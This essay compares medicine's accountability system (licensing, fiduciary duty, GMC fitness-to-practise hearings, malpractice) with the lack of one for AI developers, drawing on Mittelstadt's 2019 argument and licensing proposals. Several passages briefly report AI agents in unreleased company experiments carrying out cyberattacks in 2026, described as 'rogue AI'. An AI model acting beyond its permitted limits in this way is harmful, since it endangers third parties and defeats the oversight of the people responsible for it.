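# Professional accountability in medicine and whether AI developers could be held to it

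## What a profession is and how medicine holds doctors to account

Professional accountability is the set of rules and institutions through which members of an occupation answer for their work. Medicine has one of the most developed versions. A doctor must be licensed, owes duties to each patient, and can be sued for careless treatment or lose the right to practise. People who design, train and test artificial intelligence systems mostly face nothing comparable. Brent Mittelstadt (2019) built an argument about AI ethics around this gap in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, and writers on AI policy have since disagreed about whether to try to close it.

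In everyday English a "profession" can be any job, but in the narrower sense it is an occupation with specialised training, duties to clients and the public, and power to decide who may practise. That power is the most important part of the definition. The sociologist Eliot Freidson (1989), in *Theory and the Professions*, defined a profession as an occupation whose members control recruitment, training and the work they do. For example, it is largely other surgeons who judge whether a surgeon has done well, whereas a sales assistant is judged by a shop manager. The old crafts had this control too, so Freidson added a second condition, that the work must require abstract knowledge, which recruits today usually learn at a university.

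### Why professions exist

That is an odd privilege, and sociologists have explained it in two ways.

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons, in *The Social System* (1951), began with the patient, who is frightened, needs help and cannot tell good treatment from bad. Parsons observed that most people believe their own doctor is among the best in the area, which cannot be true for most of them. One suburban practitioner reported that in several years only one patient had asked which medical school he went to. Such patients are easy to exploit, and shopping around will not protect them. A government inspector without medical training could judge treatment little better. So society lets doctors set their own standards and judge one another, and in return doctors put the patient's welfare ahead of their own gain.

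The bargain does not require doctors to be selfless. In *The Professions and Social Structure*, Parsons (1939) wrote that "doctors are not altruists." He thought that doctors and businessmen want much the same things, achievement and recognition, but that their institutions set different rules for getting them. A businessman may advertise and turn away customers who look unlikely to pay, but a doctor who did so at that time would have lost standing among colleagues.

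William Goode (1957), in *Community Within a Community*, explained why practitioners put up with control by their peers. Clients and colleagues judge the same work differently, so each member accepts the profession's discipline in return for protection from charges that colleagues think unfair. The difference is clearest with errors. Colleagues take a statistical view, since any competent doctor will eventually miss something, but a patient whose tumour went unnoticed has no reason to share that view.

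The second account dates from the 1970s and is less flattering. In *Professions Today* (2018), Magali Sarfatti Larson looks back on her 1977 book, which described professionalization (the process by which an occupation gains training requirements, associations, a code, licensing and discipline) as a "project" that reformers inside an occupation pursue. They tie a scarce kind of education to a desirable kind of job. Recruits accept the longer training because it leads to a protected market. Only the state can guarantee that protection, so it has to be persuaded. According to Freidson, an occupation has no power beyond its knowledge and skill, so its association tells legislators that the work is vital, that laypeople cannot judge it and that members will discipline each other. This argument is more or less Parsons's theory, and a code of ethics helps to support it. Freidson thought that professions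 rarely, if ever, perform as well as they claim.

Parsons's and Larson's accounts often describe the same facts. An entrance examination keeps out the incompetent, and it also limits the number of competitors. In *Professional Occupations and Organizations*, Muzio, Aulakh and Kirkpatrick compare the two accounts and show how different the same rule can look under each. The accounts are not strictly rivals, since Larson's better explains how a monopoly comes about and Parsons's better explains why a legislature might have good reason to grant one. Larson has since acknowledged that she wrote as if each profession were united from the start, when its leaders had to create that unity, and that she neglected the fact that the classic professions were mostly male and white. Her account also fits England and the United States better than Germany, where the state itself ran the examinations.

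Harold Wilensky (1964), in *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, used the histories of eighteen occupations to identify a typical sequence by which occupations become professions: people start doing the work full time, a training school opens, then a university course, then local and national associations, then state licensing and a formal code of ethics. He expected very few newer occupations to complete this sequence and gain the authority that doctors and lawyers have. One obstacle is that an occupation's knowledge may be so vague that laypeople think they already have it, or so narrow that others can reduce it to a routine. Wilensky (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled with some astonishment how many leaders of professional associations had read the paper and asked him to help them achieve professional status.

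In his 1988 book on professions, Andrew Abbott emphasised competition between occupations over who gets to handle a problem. *The system of professions*, a review with the same title as the book, gives the examples of psychotherapists taking over troubles that people once brought to the clergy, and of lawyers and accountants negotiating a border between their work. Abbott thought that abstract knowledge distinguishes the winners, because it lets a profession redescribe a new problem as one of its own, and that no profession's territory is therefore ever quite safe. Understanding Society's *The professions as an object of study* (2008) quotes his point that licences and codes do not distinguish them, since almost any occupation can acquire these.

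### The parts of medicine's system

A licence is a legal permit that a person must have to do the work, and the authorities can take it away. It also gives doctors access to other privileges, such as admitting patients to hospital, prescribing drugs and ordering laboratory tests, according to *Medical Personnel*, an encyclopedia article on American medicine. Certification is a weaker control because it is voluntary. An American doctor with a state licence may lawfully practise cardiology without certification from the specialist board, although hospitals often insist on it. A third control is the accreditation of medical schools. Professions have traditionally wanted exclusive control of licensing, certification and accreditation, according to *Professional Licensure, Organizational Behavior, and the Public Interest*, and have often got it.

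A licensed doctor also has a duty to put each patient's interests ahead of the doctor's own. A legal duty of this kind is called a fiduciary duty. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor had developed a commercially valuable cell line from a patient's removed spleen without telling the patient. California's Supreme Court held that a doctor must disclose such a financial or research interest before asking for consent. English courts have been more reluctant to use the word "fiduciary", and in England the duty to put patients first rests more on the regulator's professional standards.

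A loyal doctor can still be incompetent, so the law also applies a professional standard of care, which judges a doctor's conduct by the accepted practice of the profession, as experts describe it. The classic English statement is *Bolam* (1957), under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have accepted what he did. This gives doctors much of the power to set the legal standard, though judges have since taken some of it back. They can reject expert opinion that is illogical (*Bolitho*, 1997), and when deciding which risks a patient should be told about, they now ask what a reasonable patient would want to know (*Montgomery*, 2015).

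A patient enforces that standard by suing for malpractice, which is negligence by a professional. She must prove that the doctor owed her a duty, fell below the standard and thereby harmed her. If she wins, she gets money.

Ethics committees act before anything has gone wrong. Research ethics committees, which Americans call institutional review boards, decide whether a study on human subjects may begin. Hospital ethics committees mostly advise, for example when a family and a medical team disagree about withdrawing life support. The disciplinary body, a board or tribunal, handles punishment. It hears complaints against practitioners and can restrict or end their right to practise.

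### A missed diagnosis, from complaint to sanction

Suppose a woman sees her general practitioner three times about rectal bleeding. Each time, he diagnoses haemorrhoids without examining her or ordering tests. Ten months later, a hospital finds bowel cancer. She complains to the General Medical Council (GMC), which keeps the register of doctors allowed to practise in the United Kingdom.

The GMC first has to decide whether the case concerns it. Under its *Sanctions guidance* (2024), the legal question is whether the doctor may pose a "current and ongoing risk" to the public, and the aim is not to punish him for the past. If staff see no such risk, they can close the case and perhaps notify his employer. If they do see one, they open an investigation and collect medical records, witness statements and expert reports, as the GMC explains in its guide for doctors. They may also commission an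 assessment of his performance, as Kingsley Napley's *GMC fitness to practice procedures* describes. The expert reporting on this case would be another general practitioner, who would say whether the care fell below, or seriously below, what a reasonably competent colleague would have given. In serious cases, a separate tribunal can restrict the doctor's practice or suspend him during the investigation.

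The doctor can respond, and evidence that he has understood the mistake and retrained will count in his favour. The file then goes to two case examiners, one of whom is a doctor. They apply the "realistic prospect" test rather than deciding what happened. According to *GMC investigations*, by the doctors' defence body MDDUS, the test is whether there is a genuine possibility, neither remote nor fanciful, that a tribunal would find the allegations true and find his fitness to practise impaired badly enough to justify action on his registration. The examiners can close the case, issue a warning, agree undertakings with him (such as a promise to retrain) or send him to a tribunal. Both must agree on the outcome; if they cannot, a GMC committee decides (Mondaq, *The General Medical Council's Fitness to Practise Procedures*).

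The Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service runs the hearing. It is part of the GMC but operates separately, and its panels include both doctors and laypeople. A panel first decides what happened, on the balance of probabilities, then whether the doctor's fitness to practise is impaired today and, if so, what should follow. Cases about a missed diagnosis often fail at the second stage. The High Court held in *Calhaem* (2007) that ordinary negligence does not amount to misconduct and that a single lapse is less likely to qualify than several, unless it is grave. Three consultations without an examination therefore look worse than one. Even when a panel finds past misconduct, that does not prove the doctor is unfit to practise now. Chambers' *GMC v Anjum* reports that the High Court dismissed a GMC appeal on that basis.

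If the panel finds impairment, it can accept undertakings, place conditions on the doctor's registration, suspend him for up to twelve months or erase him from the register, according to MDU's *What sanctions might I face at a fitness to practise panel hearing?* and the Medical Act. A doctor who is erased must wait five years before applying to return. If the panel finds no impairment, it may still issue a warning. The doctor can appeal to the High Court.

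In the United States, the Medical Board of California must prove a violation by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the British one. The state Attorney General's office files the formal accusation, and an administrative law judge hears the case and proposes a decision to the board. The public learns nothing of the complaint until there is an accusation, according to the board's *Complaint Process*.

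Neither regulator compensates the patient. For that, the woman in Leeds must sue, and she may find it hard to prove that the doctor's carelessness caused her harm. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a general practitioner had mistaken a cancerous lump for a harmless one, and the delay in treatment had cut the patient's chance of long-term survival from 42 to 25 per cent. The patient lost in the House of Lords, by three votes to two, because he would probably not have survived long term even with prompt treatment. A patient can therefore receive nothing even when the doctor was careless. When a claim against a general practitioner in the English National Health Service does succeed, a state-backed scheme normally pays, so discipline affects the doctor more directly than a lawsuit does.

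### How medicine acquired the system

Medicine acquired these features at different times. The American Medical Association adopted a code of ethics in 1847, the year of its founding. The code dealt with professional conduct and, as Mittelstadt notes, took a paternalistic view of the duty to benefit patients. It also barred members from consulting with practitioners who rejected orthodox medicine, chiefly homeopaths. By then most states had repealed or abandoned their licensing laws, so a doctor who ignored the code could keep working.

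Licensing returned in the last decades of the century. An 1882 law in West Virginia required every doctor to have a diploma from a reputable medical college, ten years' practice in the state or a pass in an examination. The state board rejected the diploma of Frank Dent, who belonged to a rival school of medicine called eclecticism, and a court fined him for practising anyway. In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889) the US Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously. It reasoned, as Parsons would half a century later, that anyone may need a doctor but few can judge one, so patients have to rely on the licence. The case is also consistent with Larson's account. James Reeves, the physician who had campaigned hardest for the law, had also founded the state medical society, and the doctors who lost out were its members' competitors.

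Control of training followed. In 1910 Abraham Flexner, a schoolmaster working for the Carnegie Foundation, reported on all 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada. Many were businesses with few laboratories and hardly any entry requirements, and he wanted only 31 to survive. Schools were already closing before his report, and more closed afterwards as licensing boards raised their demands. Standards rose, and medicine became harder to enter. Five of the seven schools for Black students had closed by 1923.

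The rules on medical research grew out of abuses of its subjects. After the Second World War, an American court at Nuremberg tried Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners. Its 1947 judgment included ten principles, the Nuremberg Code, beginning with the subject's voluntary consent. In practice, the Code bound hardly anyone. The US Public Health Service had been following some 400 Black men with untreated syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, since 1932, and it kept withholding treatment for 25 years after the Code appeared, until a newspaper story stopped the study in 1972. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which gave review boards a basis in statute and created the commission that wrote the Belmont Report (1978). The report is based on respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

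Britain changed how it disciplines doctors under similar pressure. Muzio and colleagues point to the children who died after heart surgery in Bristol and to Harold Shipman, a general practitioner who murdered his patients. An inquiry into Shipman's crimes faulted the GMC for looking after doctors' interests. By 2012 the GMC had dropped the criminal standard of proof, moved hearings to the separate tribunal service and begun periodic checks on every licensed doctor.

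The Belmont Report also contributed to the approach that now dominates the teaching of medical ethics. Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher who helped to draft it, and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* in 1979. Their approach, principlism, has four principles: autonomy (respect the patient's own choices), beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (avoid harm) and justice (distribute benefits and burdens fairly). None outranks the others. Users have to specify what each principle requires in a given case and balance the principles when they conflict, as when a competent adult refuses a blood transfusion that would save her life. In that case autonomy normally prevails, and a doctor who transfuses her anyway is likely to be sued. Mittelstadt observes that ward staff seldom cite the principles by name. They work from hospital policies and earlier cases, in which other people have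 already specified much of what the principles require.

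## Mittelstadt's argument that AI lacks medicine's structures

By the time Mittelstadt wrote his 2019 paper, at least 84 initiatives by companies, governments and other bodies had published ethical principles for AI. A review found that many were converging on something close to principlism. The European Commission's expert group, for example, chose respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, that people can find out how a system works and who answers for it). Only explicability has no obvious counterpart in medicine's list of principles.

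Medicine has the best-studied tradition of applied ethics. Mittelstadt argued that its principles affect what doctors do because of the structures around them, and that AI development lacks four of these: common aims and fiduciary duties, professional history and norms, proven methods of turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. Without these structures, a company that adopts a list of principles gives up nothing and may gain public trust, while lawmakers get a reason to delay regulation. He based this argument on a comparison of the two fields and did not measure whether companies behaved better after adopting principles.

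### Whose interests come first

Doctors disagree about what health is, but a doctor and a patient both want the patient to get better. In Mittelstadt's view, this common aim makes ethical decisions in medicine cooperative. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. A developer of software that scores insurance applicants works for a company that wants to sell it, while the insurer wants to avoid expensive customers and the applicants want cheap cover. Applying a principle such as fairness then means deciding which of them loses out. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) makes the related point that general AI principles look too broad from inside a profession, whose duties come from its own role.

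Hospitals have budgets too, and private companies develop many new treatments, but Mittelstadt argued that strict regulation limits how far medical institutions can put money ahead of patients, while the rules for AI companies are patchier. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Principles are no guarantee of ethical AI, says Oxford ethicist* (2019), a press release about the paper, he called AI developers "often well-meaning" but said that they will often put commercial interests first. He took some hope from protests by Google's staff, but thought it unacceptable for the public to depend on employees who may suffer serious consequences for speaking up.

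One response is to require the missing loyalty by law. Jack Balkin, an American law professor, proposed making companies such as Facebook and Google "information fiduciaries", which would owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty like those of doctors and lawyers. More than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a bill to impose similar duties in December 2018.

Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, feared that the idea would encourage complacency and crowd out stronger regulation. Their main legal objection, summarised in the blog post *Symposium*, is that directors of a listed company already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders. What is good for Facebook's users will often be bad for its shareholders, so owing duties to users as well would divide the directors' loyalties. Most doctors have no such conflict. Khan and Pozen also doubted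 that Facebook could put users first while only advertisers paid it, and Balkin had ruled out dismantling that business model.

*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) takes Balkin's side. The legal conflict looks manageable, because directors may not break the law to enrich shareholders, and a statutory duty to users would be law. Fund managers already owe loyalty to clients while their firms have shareholders. The commercial conflict is harder to remove, although it should be milder at an AI company that earns its revenue from subscriptions than at one that sells advertising. A bigger problem for AI is that the people at risk are often not users. When a court uses software to score a defendant, the court is the user, so a duty of loyalty to users would not protect the defendant.

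### A short history and few settled norms

Medicine revised its norms over a long period, often after scandals such as Tuskegee. Mittelstadt saw no comparable case in AI of a failure leading the field to recognise specific duties. AI developers also come from many disciplines with different habits and obligations. They most closely resemble software engineers, whom the law has not generally treated as professionals because they have neither licences nor a well-defined professional standard of care. The main computing associations, the ACM and the IEEE, have codes of ethics, but these are short and abstract compared with the American Medical Association's.

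Mittelstadt also thought that norms would be hard to develop. A surgeon usually sees what happens to the patient, but a developer may never learn whom a system has harmed. Large teams build these systems, often no one understands the whole, and a fault can rarely be traced to one person. Suppose a hiring program unfairly gives women lower scores. One group collected the old hiring records, another decided what the program should predict, someone else set the pass mark, and the customer skipped a recommended check. Each choice may have looked reasonable at the time, and rules for good developers are hard to write when nobody can tell in advance which choices will do harm.

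AI research may now have had scandals of its own. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) describe badly designed company experiments in the summer of 2026 that led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models involved had not been released to the public. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI research, which is close to what medicine did after its research scandals. But the Nuremberg Code did not stop the Tuskegee study, which suggests that scandals and codes may not be enough without legislation.

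Elizabeth Seger, a researcher in AI governance, thinks this sort of criticism leaves out part of what principles do. Medical schools repeat "do no harm" even though it settles few hard cases and can be invoked on either side of the debate about assisted dying. In her view, the repetition shapes what young doctors notice and what their colleagues will tolerate. The principle of autonomy likewise helped displace the old attitude that the doctor knows best. She hopes principles such as fairness could make AI developers less driven by efficiency and scale. She also wants regulation, and argues that principles and regulation make each other more effective. For example, a doctor who believes in autonomy will make sure a patient understands her options, where another doctor might only collect her signature.

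That convincingly explains why rules need a sympathetic culture, but it is less clear that principles can create one among AI developers. The medical profession's disapproval matters to students because its members will examine them, hire them and perhaps one day discipline them, whereas an AI developer's prospects depend much more on their employer.

### Turning principles into practice

Mittelstadt pointed out that fairness is an "essentially contested" concept, which reasonable people interpret in conflicting ways even though almost everyone is in favour of it. Software that predicts reoffending is a good example. One might call it fair if its "high risk" labels are correct equally often for Black and white defendants, or if it wrongly labels the same share of the people in each group who would not reoffend. If the two groups reoffend at different rates, a program that sometimes gives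 the label wrongly can meet both standards only by missing a larger share of the reoffenders in one group, which may also seem unfair. A company that promises fairness has not said which of these three kinds of equality it will give up.

Medicine has ways of working through such questions, including ethics committees, professional boards and earlier cases. AI had some possible methods, such as value-sensitive design, which brings the people affected and their values into the design process. But Mittelstadt noted that researchers had tried these methods mostly in universities, and that it was hard to use them to show how far a finished product reflected the intended values. They also take time and money that companies may be unwilling to spend.

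Companies have since set up "responsible AI" programmes with risk management, benchmarks and incident reporting. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) still describes a persistent gap between principles and daily development, but the studies it cites as evidence are from 2021 and 2022. Mittelstadt's scepticism has become common. According to *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024), many AI ethicists now agree that the focus on high-level principles has at best been insufficient.

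Véliz was more hopeful than Mittelstadt about borrowing from medicine. In *Three things digital ethics can learn from medical ethics*, she recommended copying its ethical codes, ethics committees and respect for autonomy. Almost no hospitals had ethics committees before the 1970s and almost all have one now, which suggests that AI developers would not need centuries to build something similar. Véliz's committees would include a technical expert, an ethicist, a lawyer, a risk specialist and a member of the public. They could block grossly unethical projects. In less clear cases, a company could go ahead against their advice, but it would carry more of the blame if things went wrong. Members would keep their jobs whatever they recommended.

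Véliz also argued that a code can be enforced without being law. Her example, though, is a doctor who loses his licence for having a sexual relationship with a patient, and AI developers have no licence to lose. She recognised this difficulty, and favoured licensing computer scientists and engineers and imposing fiduciary duties on those who handle personal data. Her view is therefore closer to Mittelstadt's than it first appears, since she thought that much of what he said AI lacked could be created.

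Autonomy may be the hardest of the three to copy. In a clinic, a patient can weigh a painful treatment against a shorter life and decide for herself. Nyrup (2021), in *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, observes that such consent works only when the trade-off is between one person's own values. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some governments wanted contact-tracing apps to collect data centrally, which might have helped research but put privacy at risk. Individuals could not each choose their own balance between the two. When enough people share their data, software can also infer private facts about those who refused.

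Nyrup therefore prefers public health to the clinic as a model, because public health institutions make decisions for whole populations. He borrows Norman Daniels and James Sabin's procedure, "accountability for reasonableness". The institution must publish its reasons, rely only on reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, and let people challenge the decision. Voluntary or public regulation must ensure that it does. People may then accept a decision as legitimate even if they think it wrong, as they might accept an acquittal after a fair trial. Nyrup would keep the general principles to state what is at stake.

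This handles contested concepts better than another list of principles would, because nobody has to agree on what fairness means in general. But it still depends on enforcement, because under a voluntary scheme a company can stop hearing appeals once they become expensive.

### The missed diagnosis again, with an AI system

The last of Mittelstadt's four differences also concerns enforcement. Unlike a medical tribunal, the ACM and the IEEE can at most expel a member, who can keep working because the job generally requires no licence.

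Suppose the woman in Leeds with rectal bleeding now describes her symptoms to a diagnostic program at her general practitioner's surgery. The program rates her risk of cancer as low, the doctor accepts the rating without examining her, and a hospital finds the cancer ten months later.

The doctor owes the patient the same duties as before. The company that made the program may owe her an ordinary duty to take care, as other manufacturers do, but it has no duty to put her interests ahead of its own. She is not its customer. The developers who trained the program have never met her, and they answer to the company.

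An expert can say whether a competent general practitioner would have relied on the program. Judging whether the developers fell below a professional standard is much harder, because there is no settled practice for how many bowel cancers their test data should have contained or how many missed cancers are too many. A program that flags more patients will miss fewer tumours but send more healthy people for colonoscopies. Somebody has to set the threshold for flagging for everyone, and Nyrup would want an institution to publish and defend that sort of decision.

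The woman might avoid the question of carelessness by relying on strict liability, which is liability for harm whether or not anyone was careless. British law imposes it on the makers of defective products, but whether it covers software supplied on its own is unsettled, and one wrong answer does not prove that a program is defective. She would still have to show that the delay caused her harm, which the patient in *Gregg v Scott* failed to do. The traditional claim against the doctor may well be her simplest option.

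The General Medical Council can hear her complaint about the doctor, but it keeps no register of AI developers. If the program counts as a medical device, the regulator for medicines and devices can investigate it, restrict its sale or have it recalled. That would protect other patients, but it wouldn't decide whether any developer should keep working. The parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) warns that no single body co-ordinates AI regulation in the United Kingdom and that some people who are harmed will get no redress. It also criticises technology companies' freedom to pass liability on to those who deploy their systems. Here, liability could pass to the surgery, which is poorly placed to find flaws in the program. The European Union also has a gap, and Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) reports renewed calls for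 AI liability rules there after a proposed directive was withdrawn.

As for sanctions, the doctor could lose his registration, and the company could have to pay damages. The company might also dismiss a developer, who could start the same work elsewhere the next month.

So far a doctor has remained involved. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (2026) expects that AI agents may soon take part in medical decisions with little or no real-time human oversight, and proposes auditable records of their ethical reasoning and explicit conditions for a human override. If the woman had consulted such a system at home, the General Medical Council might have had nobody to investigate. The company would be the obvious party to hold liable, and a disclaimer might not protect it. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that a German court held Google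 liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. The court treated the summaries as Google's own, though the case did not concern medical negligence.

### What Mittelstadt recommended

One of Mittelstadt's five recommendations was that AI ethics initiatives explain how their principles would take effect, with binding accountability structures, documentation of models and data, and independent audits. He suggested questions to ask about any statement of principles, including who wrote it, how outsiders will know whether anyone is following it, and what happens to those who do not. He also wanted researchers to study real systems inside companies, so that the field could build up precedents as medicine has. He warned against treating ethical problems as design flaws with technical fixes, since people will continue to disagree about values and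 will have to keep working through those disagreements.

The remaining two recommendations are harder to reconcile. One is to license developers of high-risk AI. He called it a "regulatory oddity" that society licenses professionals but not the people who build systems to assist or replace them. For instance, the developers of a program that reads scans don't need the licence a radiologist does. Licensing could begin with systems that carry elevated risk or serve the public sector, such as facial recognition for the police. The other recommendation is to move from professional ethics to organisational ethics, because a focus on unethical individuals distracts from unethical companies and business models.

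Medicine regulates both organisations and individuals. English hospitals answer to one regulator and their doctors to another, the General Medical Council, so one could consistently want both kinds of regulation for AI. But Mittelstadt's own account of AI teams supports organisational ethics more strongly than licensing. If nobody can trace a failure to one developer, a disciplinary body will struggle to decide whom to discipline, and a company may readily put forward a junior employee to take the blame. A licence would be more useful where one named person had to approve a system and could refuse.

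Mittelstadt did not expect stronger legal or professional mechanisms in the near term. AI development was not a unified profession and had no formal commitment to public service, and new rules would have to fit the existing law of many sectors. Proposals to license computing professionals went back to at least 1978 and had made little progress.

Mittelstadt has aimed his recent public comments at companies. In *Expert Comment*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue that the public should not settle for the prospect of economic growth from companies that themselves warn of existential risks. This fits Mittelstadt's call for organisational ethics, though it does not rule out licensing developers too.

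## The cases for and against licensing AI developers

Mittelstadt called for licensing the developers of high-risk AI but did not say in any detail how a licence would work. Other writers have since done so. They begin their case with a developer who wants to do the right thing but would lose their job for it.

### The developer who refuses alone

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, describe a company building software to guide hiring. Its developers notice that the tool discriminates against minorities and that correcting this may make it perform worse. They tell their managers, who are indifferent and may threaten to replace them. The example is a composite. Developers had often approached the three researchers at conferences to ask whether they should risk their jobs over such a problem.

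A social dilemma exists when society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but each person would lose so much by behaving that way that they don't. The following example of the developers' dilemma uses invented numbers. Suppose Ana and Ben, who are equally good developers, are each deciding whether to build the discriminatory tool. Each values having a job at 10 points and loses 4 points if the tool is released, because they have to live with the result. If only one refuses, the company dismisses that person, and the other builds the tool and gets a 5-point bonus. If both refuse, the company cannot replace them and has to fix the tool.

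| | Ben builds | Ben refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana builds** | Ana 6, Ben 6 | Ana 11, Ben −4 |
| **Ana refuses** | Ana −4, Ben 11 | Ana 10, Ben 10 |

Ana does better by building, whatever Ben does. She gets 6 instead of −4 if he builds, and 11 instead of 10 if he refuses. Ben reasons the same way, so both build and get 6, when both could have had 10 by refusing. If both needed a licence and would lose it for building the tool, building would take 20 points from each of them, because it would end a career and not just a job. Refusing would then be better for each of them, whatever the other did.

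Strümke and colleagues therefore want a mandatory licence for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk systems, with national organisations keeping the register and maintaining the code. A company would gain little by dismissing a developer who refused to break the code, since the same code would bind any replacement. They argue that putting ethicists into development teams would not have this effect, because the ethicists would be employees facing the same dilemma.

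The licence in this example also depends on enforcement. If the disciplinary body catches only one offender in four, the expected loss from building falls to 5 points. Ana should still refuse if she expects Ben to refuse (10 against 6), but if she expects him to build, she does better by building too (1 against −4). A weakly enforced licence therefore works only where developers already trust each other to follow the code. Licensing also fails if the company can move the work to a country that doesn't require a licence. Strümke and colleagues say they are uncertain whether professionalization would have the effect they hope for.

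### Sharma's proposal

A code that only told Ana and Ben to be fair would not settle whether they could build the tool. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, wants more definite rules. Her article *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) opens with the hundreds of AI tools that companies and researchers produced during the Covid-19 pandemic, many of them to diagnose patients or predict how ill they would become. A review of 62 such models found none fit for clinical use, yet hospitals had already started using tools of this kind. Sharma attributes the failures to basic errors by the people who trained and tested the tools.

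Under her plan, a federal board would license anyone who builds commercial AI products. Academic research and open-source work would need no licence, just as a doctor who studies new treatments in a laboratory is not practising medicine. The board would include lay members and would decide which jobs count as AI development. Training a model clearly would count, but compiling the data or testing the result might not. The board could also create lesser licences, like those for nurse practitioners in medicine.

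The research exemption looks harder to defend than it did in 2025. The cyberattacks of summer 2026 came from company experiments with unreleased models, and the developers who ran those experiments might not have needed Sharma's licence. Her board could close this gap by treating all research at a company that sells AI as commercial work.

The board and the professional associations would write binding technical and ethical standards. Sharma takes as a model the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders, which took six years of literature reviews, field tests and public comment. One standard might require developers to audit training data for bias, which would give Ana something more specific than "fairness" to cite when she refused.

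Colleagues or members of the public could report a developer to a tribunal, which could impose a fine, order retraining, or suspend or revoke the licence. People harmed by a system could also sue its developers for malpractice, even if they had never dealt with the company, and no contract could exclude that liability. Under a British version of this plan, the woman in Leeds could sue the developers of the program that missed her cancer. Sharma thinks compulsory records of design decisions would help people in her position find out what went wrong. The records would not help her prove that the delay harmed her, and the claim in *Gregg v Scott* failed for lack of such proof.

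When a large team has built an AI system, a tribunal would have to decide whom to discipline. Sharma looks to the 1981 collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had approved an unsafe design change by word of mouth and assumed someone else would catch any mistakes. Afterwards, he argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part of the work. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers held instead that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would apply the same rule to AI, so whoever gave final approval to a system would be responsible for everything from the choice of data to red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

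This is the strongest part of her proposal, because it works even when nobody can say who made the mistake, and it gives one person the power to refuse approval and a reason to use it. The comparison with buildings is limited, though, because an engineer could have calculated that the walkway's connections were too weak, whereas no calculation shows that a large AI model is safe. The approver would have to answer for failures that nobody knew how to predict, so the most careful people might turn the job down.

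Some critics think AI is too young to have professional standards. Sharma replies that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and that a standard can ban the worst practices while experts still disagree about the best. She also sees the field's immaturity as a reason to professionalize it, since having to agree on standards would force it to mature. American medicine partly supports her, because West Virginia started licensing doctors in 1882, when they had few effective treatments, and better training followed. But the same law stopped Frank Dent from practising, and an AI board might also mistake current methods for the only sound ones.

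In October 2026, after the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, Sharma told Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*, that she had not expected rogue AI so soon. She repeated her proposal and stressed that members of a profession could dissent from an order without resigning. But she called it "not a quick fix" and said it would take more than a licensing law, because developers first need ways to meet, share information and build skills. Wilensky found roughly this sequence in older professions, where associations came before licences. Developers would therefore wait years for the protection a licence is meant to provide.

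In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*, Suskind (2025), a surgeon, asks for much less. Suskind's draft "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, would have developers promise, among other things, not to build tools that nobody can oversee, control or reverse. No board would hear complaints, and a developer who broke the oath could keep working. The oath wouldn't change Ana's salary or bonus, and could only make her feel guiltier about building the tool. A little guilt might be enough to make her refuse if she trusted Ben to refuse too, since building would then gain her just 1 point. She would have to feel far guiltier to refuse alone.

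### Protectionism and feasibility

Licence holders benefit when few others can get a licence. Sharma concedes that some American licences are hard to justify, and that cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. But she notes that even harsh critics of licensing accept it where customers cannot judge the quality of a service, which was Parsons's argument about doctors.

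Her main answer is to design the board well. Practising developers should not outnumber its other members, and a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the standards. She also wants the board to be well funded, because state medical boards are short of staff and discipline too few doctors. She relies, too, on a Supreme Court ruling that exposed licensing boards to antitrust law. However, that ruling concerned a state dental board, and antitrust law may not reach the federal board she proposes.

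Sharma wants developers to write the standards because she thinks officials lack the expertise. The more power she gives outsiders, the more her board would resemble the regulators she distrusts. But giving developers more power is also risky, because many of the leading experts work for a few large companies. Strümke and colleagues warned that such companies might "support" a professional body to influence its code. Sharma expects licensing developers to weaken the large companies, because developers could take their licences to a rival or a start-up. She thinks licensing companies or models would favour the businesses that already dominate.

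Licensing may also be impractical. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2024), in *Licensing AI Engineers*, saw the appeal of Sharma's idea but wrote that it had never seemed feasible and that he was not sure it was now. He gave no reasons, but there are some obvious ones. The people who build AI include statisticians, physicists and hobbyists, some already belong to another profession, and many could do the same work from another country. Strümke and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say who counts as an AI developer, but respond that until someone decides, companies can claim that their employees are not AI developers.

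A government could avoid much of this difficulty by licensing only the people who give final approval to high-risk systems. It would have far fewer people to identify and would keep the best part of the Hyatt Regency rule. But Ana and Ben would not get the protection that Strümke and colleagues wanted for them.

### Malpractice or strict liability

Licensing might also change how courts judge AI developers. Sharma believes that American judges will not apply a professional standard of care to AI developers until developers are licensed. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) disagrees. He considers licensing neither necessary nor sufficient, because courts deferred to doctors' customs when medicine had little prestige and weak entry requirements. He proposes three conditions instead: the work requires judgement because the science is uncertain, even competent practitioners will sometimes cause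 serious harm, and society needs the service anyway.

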